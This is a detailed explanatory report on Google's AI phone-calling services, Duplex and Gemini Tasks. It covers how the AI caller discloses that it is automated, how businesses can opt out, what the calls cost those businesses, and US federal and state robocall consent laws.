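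Google then used a much clearer opening in a promotional video that June. According to The Verge's *Google is being vague with disclosure in early real-world Duplex calls* (2018), the caller introduced itself to the restaurant as "the Google Assistant calling to make a reservation for a client" and said that "this automated call will be recorded".

Android Authority described a demonstration from the same summer in which Duplex asked for permission to record the call. If the business refused, Duplex would call back on an unrecorded line, so a restaurant could take the automated call without being recorded. Neither GeekRadar nor Faisal mentions this option in Tasks.

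### The vague openings of 2018 and 2019

In November 2018, VentureBeat journalists used Duplex to call a restaurant and recorded the call. The caller said it was "calling from Google, so the call may be recorded" and did not mention a machine. The Verge later learned that the caller was a human operator, which explained what had looked like a broken promise to disclose AI callers. Google's operators did not necessarily mention automation, and Google thought it was enough for them to say they were calling from Google.

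That is a reasonable rule for a human caller, who has no automation to disclose, but it left restaurants without an easy way to tell whether a caller was human. The Verge's reporter could barely distinguish the operator's call from Google's automated test calls, so a host was unlikely to hear the difference. A host could conclude that a caller who didn't mention automation was human only if Google always disclosed its automated calls and the host knew that.

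When a human operator joined a call that the software had started, the restaurant had been told that the call was automated but might not have been told that a person had joined. This matters less than a machine passing for a human, but staff might speak more freely if they think only software is listening.

Google kept its disclosure unchanged when it expanded Duplex in March 2019. The Verge's *Google Duplex automated restaurant reservations expand to 43 US states* reported that Duplex began calls by saying it was an automated system and would record the conversation, although early users had found some disclosures too vague. In 2020, Google wrote that "we always disclose that you're speaking with an automated system". MacRumors (2025) reported a similar disclosure in Ask for Me, a test in which Google called auto shops and nail salons for Search users.

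Faisal writes that Duplex has identified itself as automated since its earliest public tests, but it did not do so in the calls that Google played in May 2018. The evidence mostly supports Faisal's claim for the released product, because the caller in the best-known apparent exception was a human.

### When the disclosure misses the listener

A disclosure at the start of a call works only if the person who needs it hears it. This is easy in a small shop, where one person answers the phone and handles the request, but harder in four other situations.

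#### A colleague takes over the call

If a receptionist at a car dealership hears the disclosure and then transfers Gemini to the service desk, the person there hears only a fluent voice asking for a Friday appointment. The receptionist might mention that an AI is calling, but Google can't rely on that.

Oberoi reports that Call for Me introduces itself once a real person joins the line, rather than to a recorded menu. But the service desk may be the second real person on the call, and so could miss the introduction. None of the reports on Tasks describes a repeated disclosure.

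Gemini could repeat its introduction after every transfer, or whenever it hears a new voice. This would take a few seconds and could become annoying if the system mistook one speaker for two. After the first introduction, a shorter reminder would probably be enough. Gemini already makes a similar announcement in Call for Me when a user takes over the call.

#### The call goes to voicemail

Reports on Tasks do not explain whether Gemini leaves voicemail messages. If it does, it has to wait for the greeting to finish before disclosing that it is an AI. Otherwise, the recording may miss the disclosure, and the employee who plays it later may think an ordinary customer is asking for a table.

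A voicemail message would also need a callback number, and the business would need to know whether that number reaches the customer or Google. It is safer for Gemini to hang up and tell the user that nobody answered, but a business that relies on voicemail while its staff are busy could then lose the booking.

#### The listener does not follow English well

The person answering may speak very little English. A cook who picks up the phone might understand "table", "four" and "seven o'clock" but miss "automated", and could take the booking correctly without realizing that the caller was a machine.

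"Google" may be the easiest word in the disclosure to recognize, but a listener who catches only that word could think a Google employee is calling. "I am a computer" would be clearer than a longer sentence about an assistant on a recorded line. Repeating the disclosure in the listener's own language would be better still, though neither GeekRadar nor Faisal reports that Tasks can do this. Giving Gemini an obviously synthetic voice would work in any language, but it would undo much of Google's work to make Duplex sound natural.

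#### The business's own AI answers

If an AI receptionist answers, there may be no person at the business to deceive during the call. The owner may still want to know later that an AI called to make the booking, and could find the disclosure in a recording or transcript.

The receptionist might also handle AI callers differently from human ones. An owner could let it answer AI callers' questions about opening hours but have it transfer all their bookings to an employee. The receptionist would then have to recognize Gemini's introduction, which would be easier if Google always used the same words. If it transfers the call, the employee also needs to be told that the caller is an AI.

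Blake expects calls between AI agents to become common. In such a call, each side has a human who is not listening. Gemini's user might reasonably want the summary to mention that software answered the restaurant's phone, particularly if the two systems agreed on something unusual.

### The case for disclosure, and its cost

Someone who knows the caller is a machine can adjust to it. A host might say "half past seven in the evening" instead of "seven-thirty should be fine", or ask Gemini to repeat the booking. Adjusting could prevent mistakes, but it goes against the original aim of Duplex. Leviathan and Matias said the system should let people speak normally, without adapting to a machine.

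Disclosure is also a matter of fairness to the person answering. Staff may not want to give software the time and courtesy they give human callers, and they can make that choice only if they know the caller is an AI. The disclosure warns them about the recording too, which is a separate reason to be careful about what they say.

Meyer's argument also concerns people outside the call. Google's demonstration suggested to an already suspicious public that they could no longer trust a human-sounding voice on the phone to be human. If AI callers hid what they were, a cautious host might start questioning human customers or hanging up on them too. Reliable disclosure by AI callers protects human customers from this.

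Disclosure also weakens Tufekci's objection to the "ummm". Once listeners know they are talking to software, the sound is mainly a signal to wait. The objection remains strong for anyone who missed the disclosure at the start of the call, such as the person at the dealership's service desk.

The main drawback of disclosure is that some people will hang up. The Verge accepted this in 2018 and argued that they would at least have a clearer idea of who was calling. When someone hangs up, the user has to make the call or find another business, and the business that hung up may lose a customer.

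### Experiments with people who knew

In the best-known experiment on disclosing that a caller is an AI, disclosure had a very large negative effect, although the calls were sales calls. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied an online financial company in Asia whose callers offered customers a loan renewal. The experiment randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to either human sales workers or an AI voice system. Some customers were never told that the caller was an AI, while others were told before the conversation, after it or after deciding whether to buy.

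When customers weren't told they were talking to an AI, it sold as well as proficient workers and about four times as well as inexperienced ones. Telling them at the start reduced purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt with the AI and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same system.

Later disclosure did less damage to sales, but in Tasks it would defeat the purpose of disclosure. If a host learns about the AI only after confirming the table, they have already given it their time, and Google has recorded most of the conversation.

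A much larger field experiment from 2025, *Voice AI in Firms*, found far less resistance. Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group.

The AI's interviews led to 12% more job offers, and applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI. Only about 5% of applicants interviewed by the AI ended the interview because they did not want to talk to it.

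The results differ partly because the calls had different purposes. A loan customer could hang up on a salesperson and lose nothing, but an applicant who hung up might lose a chance at a job. People also became more used to talking to AI between the two experiments, and Luo and colleagues had found that customers with previous experience of AI reacted less badly to the disclosure.

A call from Tasks resembles the job interview in that the business usually has something to gain, such as a restaurant booking. But the applicants were expecting an interview, while a restaurant host may get Gemini's call in the middle of dinner service. The host may also be an hourly employee who earns nothing extra from another booking. A shop gains less from a question about stock than from a confirmed sale, so its staff have less reason to be patient with the call.

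Disclosure therefore probably hurts Tasks much less than it hurt the lender, but the interview study is too different to use for estimating the size of the effect. Google could measure it without hiding anything from businesses by randomly assigning some calls to say "automated system" and others "AI assistant", then comparing how many businesses hang up and how many complete the booking.

### Laws that require a caller to identify itself

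Several US laws require disclosure, but they differ in what the caller has to disclose and whom they protect. The table shows how they probably apply to a call that Google makes to a business on a customer's behalf. The state entries describe California's laws as enacted in 2018 and 2024, Utah's as amended in 2025 and Maine's as enacted in 2025.

| Rule | Required disclosure | Does it reach Tasks? |
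|---|---|---|
| Federal artificial-voice rule | Who is responsible for the call, and a phone number | Probably |
| Federal proposal of 2024 | That the call uses AI | Apparently never adopted |
| California bot law | That the other party is a bot | No, it applies online |
| California prerecorded-message law | Whether the message uses an AI voice | Probably not |
| Utah AI law | That the other party is AI, usually if asked | Probably not |
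| Maine chatbot law | That the consumer is not dealing with a human | Probably not |

#### The federal rule and the 2024 proposal

The main federal law on automated calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces it, confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law. According to Mondaq, the resulting requirements include identifying the party responsible for the call and, in some cases, offering a way to opt out. Callers also need consent, with some exceptions.

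The FCC's identification rule covers all artificial-voice messages, with no general exception for calls to businesses. The caller must name the responsible party at the beginning of the message and give a telephone number during or after it. After the 2024 ruling, it would be risky for Google to rely on the argument that a live conversation is not a "message", even though the word fits a recording better.

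It is less clear whose name the rule requires. In Tasks, Google's system dials the number, but only because a user has approved the call. Naming Google is enough if Google is the responsible party, but if the user is, the reported opening may leave out the required name. Call for Me avoids most of this uncertainty by giving the user's name and calling from the user's number.

The federal rule also does not require the caller to say that it is a machine. An AI could comply by giving the right company name and telephone number, without mentioning AI.

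Later in 2024, the FCC proposed to fill this gap. Its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) would have defined AI-generated calls and required callers to tell consumers when a call was AI-generated. *FCC Proposes New Rules for AI-Generated Calls and Texts* (2024), a law firm's summary of the draft, also describes new consent requirements. The FCC wrote the proposal for consumers, so it is unclear whether it would have helped a restaurant answering its business line.

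The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026, but it has worked on other telephone rules since proposing it. In October 2025, its three commissioners voted to propose simplifying or removing several of these rules. Kelley Drye's *Look Who’s Calling* reports that the plan included changing the requirement to give a phone number in prerecorded calls. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026) presents a September draft order on consent to robocalls, in a separate proceeding from the AI proposal.

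#### California, Utah and Maine

California's bot law, passed in 2018, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. The law applies to online communication, so it does not cover an ordinary phone call. A request for a table also would not normally involve that kind of deception.

In 2024, California also changed its law on prerecorded phone messages. A natural voice must introduce such a message and must now say whether the message uses a voice generated or significantly altered by AI. Gemini composes its replies during the conversation, so it does not fit the description of a prerecorded message well. A court might treat a fixed opening as prerecorded, but the rest of the call would still be live.

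Utah's law applies to suppliers that use generative AI in consumer transactions. Since amendments in 2025, a supplier generally has to disclose the AI only if a person clearly asks whether they are dealing with one, though a stricter rule applies to some high-risk conversations in licensed professions. The law would cover a garage that uses AI to answer customers' calls. In Tasks, the garage is the supplier but the AI represents the customer, so the duty probably does not apply.

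Maine's 2025 law explicitly covers spoken conversation. It bars a business dealing with consumers from using an AI chatbot in a way that would make a reasonable consumer think it was human, unless the business clearly tells the consumer that it is not. But a restaurant taking a booking is not acting as a consumer, so the law apparently does not require Gemini to identify itself to the restaurant's staff. If the restaurant used its own AI receptionist, the law could require that system to identify itself to a human customer.

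Google's promise is therefore a more direct reason than any of these laws to expect the caller to say "AI assistant". The promise may still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices and could do so if a company that publicly says it always discloses its automated callers stopped disclosing them. But the Commission would have to bring a case, and a host who missed the disclosure during a transfer might not have proof that Google broke its promise.

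## How a business can refuse the calls, and what they cost it

Google does not ask businesses for permission before Gemini calls them. A business that does not want the calls has to tell Google to stop. Many owners never look at the relevant setting, so this opt-out system lets Gemini call far more businesses than it could if they had to opt in first.

When Google was launching Duplex in 2018, Search Engine Land described its calls as "opt-out rather than opt-in." Google has taken the same approach with Tasks. Woodward wrote that businesses can opt out at any time, according to Newsroom America. The opt-out option doesn't settle whether a business that leaves the calls switched on has legally consented to them.

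### A setting that starts switched on

The first version of the setting was a single checkbox that covered both booking calls for customers and Google's own calls to check business listings (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google My Business Adds Setting For Google Assistant Calls Over Duplex*, 2018). A restaurant that wanted the bookings had to accept the listing calls too.

By the following February, Google had apparently ticked the box for all old and new listings. Specialists who manage listings for local businesses complained that Google should have asked first, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Auto Opting Businesses Into Google Assistant Calls Over Duplex* (2019). One of them, Carolyn Hajnasiewicz, unticked the box for about 200 locations and found it ticked again at every one about a week later. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Turns On Assistant Calls For Local Businesses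 After Opting Out* (2019) took her account from a forum post, and the cause may have been a software fault. Still, it would be sensible for a chain that opts out to check its settings again a week or two later.

The Verge's *How to opt out of automated Google Assistant calls to your business* explained in 2019 that owners who had not claimed their listing first had to prove ownership, which could take several days if Google sent the proof by mail. This should matter less for Tasks because Gemini calls only verified businesses. If "verified" has its usual meaning, someone at each of them can already change the setting.

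### Two ways to opt out

The quickest way for a business to refuse the calls is to tell the caller to stop. Google suggests saying "Please stop calling my business" or "Please remove my business from your list". Whoever answers can do this without a Google account, so an irritated server could opt out a restaurant whose owner wants the bookings. Google does not specify whether a spoken request stops every kind of automated call or only the kind the employee has just received.

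A business can also refuse the calls through its Business Profile. The owner opens "More", then "Business Profile settings" and "Advanced settings", and finds three switches under "Google automated calls and text messages". Two other opt-outs work outside the profile. The table shows what each option appears to cover, judging by its label and Google's descriptions of the calls.

| Opt-out | What it covers |
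|---|---|
| "Bookings and enquiries from customers" | Calls about appointments, waiting times, prices and stock |
| "Keep your profile up to date" | Calls and texts to check opening hours and other listing details |
| "Post to your profile on your behalf" | Updates Google publishes using the business's answers |
| Voicemail to +1-650-206-5555 | Calls to map the business's phone menu |
| Replying STOP | Text and WhatsApp messages |

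The third switch controls whether Google can turn an answer from a call or text into a public post on the business's profile. When it does, Google emails the owner, who can then remove the post.

A business cannot use the switches to accept some kinds of customer request and refuse others. One switch covers both bookings and questions about waiting times, so a restaurant that wants only the bookings has to accept both or refuse both. A business also cannot limit the calls to certain hours, such as the quiet part of the afternoon.

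### Whether the opt-out covers Tasks

The opt-out very likely covers Tasks, although the evidence is thin. Google's help page on customer calls mentions requests made through Search and Maps but not Tasks. Faisal reports that businesses can refuse calls from Tasks through their Business Profile or by asking during the call, but does not name the switch. It is probably "Bookings and enquiries from customers". The Verge reported that Google also used the Business Profile for opt-outs from its 2025 Ask for Me test.

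It is less clear whether a business's settings also block calls from Call for Me, the Pixel 11 feature. Those calls come from the customer's own number, so Google would have to check the settings before letting the phone dial.

### What continues after a business opts out

Google warns that a business that opts out may still occasionally get "manual calls" to confirm its information, presumably from Google's staff or contractors. The opt-out applies only to Google, so Meta's Muse could still call the same business.

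Large companies have begun to refuse AI agents more broadly. Steele notes that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site and that United Airlines has announced a policy restricting AI agents. A website can try to detect and block agents, but a restaurant with an ordinary phone line has to rely on each AI company to honor its request not to be called, or hang up every time.

### Google's limits on repeat calls and hours

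Google says it limits the number of calls "for the same info" and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning. It gives no maximum number or exact hours. It set out these limits for Search and Maps, so they may not apply to Tasks in the same form.

The limit on repeat calls should work best for questions that have the same answer for everyone. If thirty people want to know whether a toy shop has a popular doll, Google could call once and pass the answer to all thirty. It can't do this with restaurant bookings, because each customer needs a separate table.

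Google's limit on calling hours does little for restaurants. It allows a call at 7:30 on a Friday evening, in the middle of dinner service, which is the worst time for a restaurant to get one.

### Restaurants that took Duplex for spam

In May 2019, a reporter watched a bartender handle a test booking by Duplex during happy hour at Sweet Afton, an Irish pub in Astoria, New York, according to The Verge's *One year later, restaurants are still confused by Google Duplex*. The phone rang five times for that one booking. The bartender had agreed to the test twenty minutes earlier, but she let the first three calls ring because the caller ID showed "Google" and they looked like spam. She answered the fourth, listened without speaking and hung up. Duplex called again a few minutes later, in a different voice, to confirm the name on the reservation.

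A manager at another New York restaurant also tried to avoid calls from companies because so many were sales calls. Seeing Google's name on the caller ID made these businesses less likely to answer.

Other staff liked the calls or didn't mind them. The owner of an Oregon restaurant tried Duplex on the employees, who didn't object and did not believe afterwards that the caller had been an AI. A waitress in Queens who speaks English as a second language found Duplex easier to talk to than customers, who sometimes lost patience when she asked them to repeat something. Even Myriah, who called the experience "kind of creepy", thought the caller was very polite.

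These few anecdotes show how a call can go right or wrong in a busy restaurant, but not how often either happens, and The Verge could not get Google to say how many calls Duplex was making. The reporter had arranged some of the calls, and the waitress worked for the reporter's parents.

### Invoca's figures on price enquiries

When Google began calling businesses from Search in 2025, Southern suggested that businesses prepare their staff for more frequent enquiries from AI. The best available figures on the calls that followed come from Invoca, which sells call tracking and AI phone agents. *Google's AI Is Calling* (Symes, 2025) analyzes the price-request calls from Google's AI that Invoca's platform tracked between July and November that year, but does not give the number of calls or businesses.

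Calls were negligible until September. They rose by 162% in October and by another 324% in November, when the total was about eleven times September's. November accounted for 66% of all the calls in the study. Because the growth started from almost nothing, without the underlying counts it could mean a few extra calls a month for each business or several a day.

Businesses did not answer 26% of the calls. Auto repair and tire shops had the highest answer rate, at 79%, while veterinary practices answered 65%. When a person or an AI receptionist answered, 49% of the calls still ended without a price. These averages imply that a little under 40% of all the calls got a price.

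Resistance to AI may explain only part of this. Plumbers and pest control companies often told Google's caller that they had to visit before giving an estimate, and would presumably tell a human the same. The study also has no comparison with human callers, who reach busy lines too. Invoca has an interest in the result because it sells products meant to help businesses handle these calls. Its customers may differ from a family restaurant with one phone.

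### When an AI receptionist wants a name

Symes reports that many businesses train their AI receptionists to require a name and contact details before giving out prices or appointment times. The businesses want these details so that they can follow up with possible customers. Google's price-checking calls do not share them, so some calls end without a quote.

Tasks should have less trouble with bookings, because the user can use the brief to approve sharing a name and number. For a quick price check, the user may well leave them out. The receptionist's demand for these details would then fall outside the brief, and Gemini should end the call. The business can avoid this by letting the receptionist quote a price to anonymous callers or transfer them to an employee.

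AI receptionists can also cause errors in listing checks. Slang AI's *Google Business Profile* (2026) advises restaurants that use the company's receptionist to opt out of Google's automated messages, because the receptionist's answers may lead Google to publish inaccurate details.

Human staff can cause similar errors. Marqii gives the example of an employee who tells Google's caller to check the waiting list in the restaurant's app. Google might then report that the restaurant isn't accepting waiting-list enquiries, and the customer would go elsewhere. As a safeguard, Google marks changes to the listing itself as "Pending" and reviews them, which can take up to five business days.

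### Telling a real call from a fake one

An employee who mistakes a real Google call for spam may lose the business a booking, but trusting a fake one could cost it much more. Google's list of designated numbers is of limited use because fraudsters can fake caller ID.

The caller's request is a better guide. A host can safely tell any stranger when the restaurant closes, and taking a booking from a fake Google caller is no riskier than taking one from an unknown human. Staff should hang up if the caller asks for a card number, a password or a verification code. A fraudster who gets the code Google sends to confirm ownership of a listing, for example, might be able to take over the listing.

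A business that opts out should no longer get automated calls from Google, which makes fake ones easier to spot. But manual calls may continue, and a fraudster claiming to work for Google could sound the same as a real caller. Staff can decline to confirm anything, and the owner can check the listing online.

If an employee says "Please stop calling my business" to a fraudster, the request never reaches Google, but the employee may believe that the business has opted out. Owners who want to be certain can opt out through the Business Profile instead.

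### Who pays for the customer's convenience

The main complaint about the calls is that customers can request them with almost no effort, while each one takes a business several minutes. Someone who had to wait on hold might call two garages for a quote, but could ask Gemini to call six. At least five of those garages would then answer questions for a job they did not get. Woodward's minivan is a mild example, since two dealerships took a call and one got the work. Customers may also be more likely to forget or abandon bookings that took little effort, although nobody appears to have published no-show figures for Gemini's users.

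Businesses also get less from these calls than from human callers. Symes points out that staff can't win over the customer during a price check and, without contact details, can't call back later. They can only give a good price and hope to hear from the customer.

The argument for the calls is that many replace calls people would have made themselves, and others bring in customers who dislike phoning and would otherwise have chosen a business with online booking. Google tells businesses that sharing information can encourage customers to visit and buy, and it does not charge for the service. Duplex's first million bookings show that some of the calls bring in business, but not how many of those customers would have called anyway.

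An example with invented numbers shows which costs are likely to matter. Suppose Gemini calls a restaurant five times a day for two minutes each time, staff time costs $20 an hour, and half of the calls replace ones customers would have made.

| Monthly cost | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time on all the calls | 5 calls × 2 minutes × 30 days | 5 hours |
| Cost of that time | 5 hours × $20 | $100 |
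| Cost of the additional calls | Half of $100 | $50 |

If a table for four earns the restaurant $60 after costs, one extra table a month pays for the additional calls, but a no-show on a full night loses the same amount. For this restaurant, the calls are worth taking if they fill more tables than they leave empty, and the time spent on the phone hardly affects the result. The calculation leaves out timing, though, and two minutes on the phone during the dinner rush can cost the restaurant more money than ten in the afternoon.

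Businesses that mostly get price enquiries fare worse. If six plumbers each spend two minutes on a call, they use twelve minutes of paid time to give one customer a price comparison. A plumber who never quotes over the phone gets almost nothing in return.

A business could reduce the calls without refusing them by taking bookings online, since Gemini phones when a website can't handle the request. Online booking can be expensive for a small restaurant. In 2019, OpenTable's cheapest plan started at 25 cents per diner, and a plan with text reminders cost $249 a month plus $1 per diner, according to The Verge.

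Localogy's *Google Revisits the Lost Art of Calling Businesses For You* speculated that Google could eventually give priority to businesses that pay for the calls, which are now free to them. A restaurant that gets unwanted calls today might then have to pay for Gemini to call it rather than a competitor.

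## What the law says about automated calls in the five states

Google lets businesses refuse its automated calls, but many telephone laws require callers to get consent before dialing. Federal law requires consent for automated calls to mobile phones and, with exceptions, to home lines. The five excluded states passed their own laws between 1987 and 1993, when an automated call was usually a machine playing a recording.

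### The federal consent rule

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. Whether the caller needs consent depends mainly on the kind of line.

| Line called | Is consent needed for an artificial voice? |
|---|---|
| Mobile phone, private or business | Yes, except in an emergency |
| Home landline | Yes, with exceptions for some calls that aren't marketing |
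| Ordinary business landline | No general requirement |

ALFA International, a network of law firms, summarizes the mobile rule as a ban on all such calls without consent, except in emergencies. The ban applies to any cellular number, so a plumber who takes bookings on a mobile phone has the same protection as someone who uses one only for personal calls.

Using an artificial voice is enough to break this rule, no matter how the caller dials. The Act separately restricts automatic dialing systems, and in 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. A caller who picks one number and dials it isn't using such a system, but still needs consent to play an artificial voice to a mobile phone.

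Telemarketers need a resident's written consent before calling a home line with an artificial or prerecorded voice, according to Montana Legal Services Association's *Know your rights*. A company that isn't advertising anything can generally make up to three such calls to a home in any 30 days without consent.

A restaurant with an ordinary landline has no comparable right to be asked for consent before an automated call. The Act protects emergency lines, including those of hospitals and fire departments. ALFA International notes that it also bars autodialers from tying up several lines of one business, but neither provision covers a single call to a typical shop.

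The gap is narrower in practice because many small businesses answer on mobile phones. A caller can't tell which ones do from the number alone, since an owner can move a landline number to a mobile service. A company that calls many businesses therefore has to check what kind of line each number belongs to, or get consent from all of them. The recipient of an unlawful call can sue for $500, and a court can triple that amount if the caller broke the law knowingly.

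### The 2024 ruling on AI voices

The Act does not define an artificial voice. In February 2024, the FCC ruled that the term includes AI voices. Weeks earlier, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice had urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary.

The ruling covers imitations of real people, and the FCC also refused to exempt technology that claims to do the work of a live agent. A company therefore can't avoid the consent rule just because its software can hold a conversation. The FCC was interpreting a law already in force, and the ruling took effect immediately. The ruling did not change which lines the Act protects, so business landlines stayed outside the consent rule.

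The ruling has carried less weight in court since June 2025. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a dispute about advertising faxes, the Supreme Court decided that federal trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. Judges could now decide for themselves whether an AI voice is artificial. Most judges would probably agree with the FCC, since a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

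The FCC was still considering other changes in 2026, including proposals to curb unlawful calls, according to Kelley Drye's *2026 NAAG Robocall Summit* (2026), an account of a meeting held by the National Association of Attorneys General. Panelists discussed how carefully phone companies should check their customers. Stricter checks could make it harder for illegal callers to get a phone line, but they would not give businesses a new right to consent.

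### What counts as an automatic dialing-announcing device

State laws often use the term "automatic dialing-announcing device" instead of "robocall". Minnesota Statutes' *Definitions* (2025) describes a device that "selects and dials telephone numbers" and sends out "a prerecorded or synthesized voice message". The device can do this alone or with other equipment, so the definition still applies if one machine dials and another plays the message. Indiana Code's *Automatic dialing-announcing device* (2026) has the same definition.

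The word "synthesized" matters because a synthesized voice can speak words that nobody has recorded. The other three states' laws mention only recordings. Nebraska Revised Statutes' *Automatic dialing-announcing device, defined* (2026) defines the device as one that "automatically plays a recorded message". The definition in Louisiana Revised Statutes' *Consumer Telemarketing Protection Act of 1991* refers to "recorded messages", as does Montana's law.

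A smaller difference is that Louisiana's law covers equipment for "selecting or dialing" numbers, while the other four laws use "and" instead of "or". In those four states, a caller could therefore argue that the law does not cover a machine that dials a number chosen by a person, because the machine does not select the number.

The table compares the main provisions. The penalties are the highest amounts in the laws themselves, leaving aside private lawsuits.

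| State | Voice | Calls covered | What the caller needs | Main exceptions | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Prerecorded or synthesized | Any purpose | Consent, given in advance or to a live operator | Current relationship, schools, work schedules, one type of charity appeal | $50,000 |
| Indiana | Prerecorded or synthesized | Any purpose | Consent, given in advance or to a live operator | Current relationship, schools, work schedules | $10,000, then $25,000 for each later violation |
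| Nebraska | Recorded | Any purpose | A permit for sales calls, registration for others | Established relationship, schools, work schedules, local government (registration only) | $10,000 a day |
| Louisiana | Recorded | Household goods and services, polls, requests for information | Consent to each call, plus a state permit | Subscriber's request, existing customers, debts, some charity calls | Not confirmed |
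| Montana | Recorded | Sales, requests for information, data gathering, political campaigns | Permission obtained by a live operator | Order updates, replies to inquiries, existing relationship | $2,500 |

### Minnesota

Minnesota Statutes' *Use of Prerecorded or Synthesized Voice Messages* (2026) allows a caller to use one of these devices only if the recipient has already agreed to the message or a live operator first gets the recipient's consent. In 1994 the legislature defined a "message" as any call, whatever its content, so the law covers automated calls made to ask a question as well as sales calls.

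Minnesota's consent rule probably protects businesses too. The law defines a subscriber as a person who has subscribed to telephone service, along with anyone living with that person. The mention of people living together suggests a household, but the same section limits its definition of telephone solicitation to a "residential subscriber", and the consent rule omits the word "residential". Minnesota laws also commonly use "person" to include companies.

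Besides asking for permission, a live operator must state at the outset the name of the organization behind the message, the message's purpose, the kinds of goods or services it promotes, and any request for money. The device must release the line within ten seconds after the recipient hangs up, and the caller may not use the device before 9 a.m. or after 9 p.m.

The consent rule has exceptions for messages from school districts to students, parents and employees, for messages about work schedules, and for messages to people who have a current business or personal relationship with the caller. In 2009, the legislature added an exception for charities that collect clothing to benefit disabled veterans, provided they don't ask for money.

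Recipients can sue for damages. Since 2023 the attorney general has also been able to seek a civil penalty of up to $50,000. *Minnesota's Automatic Dialing-Announcing Device Law* (2024), a memo by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office mainly for political campaigns, says the office usually contacts the caller after one substantiated complaint. If at least three people complain about the same caller, the office may ask the caller to sign a promise to stop, and may sue if the caller doesn't sign promptly.

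Each complainant must sign an affidavit that gives the time of the call and evidence of who made it, and states that the recipient had not consented. The office adopted the three-complaint threshold in 2004, partly to keep political opponents from misusing the law. The office is therefore unlikely to sue over one stray call, but its memo reserves the right to act sooner, and the policy does not restrict private lawsuits.

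### Indiana

Indiana passed a nearly identical law a year after Minnesota. Indiana Code's *Restrictions on use of automatic dialing-announcing device* (2026) contains the same choice between prior consent and a live operator, and the same exceptions for schools, work schedules and current relationships, but no exception for charities. The legislature last amended this section in 2015.

Indiana Code's *Prohibited use of automatic dialing-announcing device* (2026) bars automated calls to hospitals, outpatient surgical centers and emergency medical facilities, among others. That section does not repeat the option of getting consent, so a call might be unlawful even if the hospital agrees to it.

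Indiana officials describe the law more narrowly than it is written. The state's consumer website defines a robocall as an auto-dialed call with a prerecorded message and lists the kinds that callers may make. The state's *FAQs for Political Calls* (2016) describes a ban on most prerecorded calls, whatever their subject. These descriptions fit the calls people usually complain about, but the law's text still includes the word "synthesized".

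Breaking Indiana's law is a "deceptive act", and the attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for a first violation. Indiana Code's *Deceptive act of caller; remedies and penalties* (2019) sets a maximum of $25,000 for each later violation. These penalties could add up quickly for a company that repeats a mistake on thousands of calls. A violation is also a Class C misdemeanor, which according to FindLaw can bring up to 60 days in jail and a $500 fine.

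### Nebraska

Nebraska licenses automated calls instead of requiring consent to each one. A caller selling something needs a permit from the Nebraska Public Service Commission. The permit costs $500 per device and lasts two years, according to FindLaw's copy of the law (2024). For any other purpose, the caller has to register the device, which is free. According to the commission's *Autodialer Information*, these rules cover all autodialers that call into the state, wherever they are and whatever the message.

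Nebraska law requires anyone applying to register an automatic dialing-announcing device to explain its planned use and include the message in the application (*Automatic dialing-announcing device; registration required; when; message requirements; liability; filing required*, Nebraska Revised Statutes, 2024). The message must begin by identifying the person on whose behalf the device is calling and later give a telephone number or address.

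The commission's detailed requirements are in Nebraska Public Service Commission's *Automatic Dialing-Announcing Devices Rules and Regulations* (2018). A registered caller has to:

- call between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m., or from 1 p.m. on Sundays and legal holidays
- give the name of whoever is paying for the message within 25 seconds
- keep the message to two minutes
- file each new script with the commission, with an audio file, normally within 24 hours

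The two-minute limit excludes time the recipient spends answering, for example in a poll, so Nebraska's rules allow for some exchange between the machine and the listener. But the filing rule suits a fixed message, since a caller whose software composes each sentence during the call has no complete script to file.

Nebraska's law clearly covers calls to businesses. *Automatic dialing-announcing device; certain use prohibited* (Nebraska Revised Statutes, 2023) bars a device from engaging two or more lines of a business at once. The commission's definition of an established business relationship also covers business and residential subscribers.

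Such a relationship exempts a caller from registration. The rules define it as voluntary two-way communication arising from the subscriber's inquiry, application or purchase, whether or not money is exchanged. The commission's *A How-To Guide to Placing Robo-calls* (2016) cites an insurer calling a policyholder and a drugstore telling a customer that an order is ready. Schools, employers calling about work schedules, and local governments are also exempt.

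The same guide includes a broader exception under which a call does not count as an autodialer call if a live person dials the number or plays the message. It also describes an autodialer as a device that "randomly" selects numbers, although that word does not appear in the law's definition. The guide is a set of training slides, so a court would probably give it less weight than the statute or the formal rules.

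Nebraska law, as reproduced by FindLaw, allows the Nebraska Public Service Commission to fine a violator up to $10,000 a day, with a limit of $2 million a year for each violation. A violation is also a misdemeanor, and ALFA International's *Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA)* states that the commission can seize equipment without a warrant. The commission's *Automatic Dialer Administrative Fine Procedure* sets the usual fine much lower, at $50 for each violation plus a $100 processing fee, though the staff can propose more.

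### Louisiana

Louisiana's law covers automated calls about goods, services or property for personal, family or household use, as well as polls and calls "soliciting information". The text published by Counsel Stack allows these calls only with consent, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. from Monday to Saturday. Callers may not make them on state holidays, dial numbers at random or in sequence, or leave the equipment unattended.

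Unlike the laws in Minnesota and Indiana, Louisiana's allows callers to get consent through the automated device itself. Louisiana Revised Statutes' *Agreement of consent to receive calls* (2024) provides for either a live operator who introduces the recording or a device with a feature that lets the listener agree. A recording that asked people to press 1 to continue might qualify. This consent lasts only for that call.

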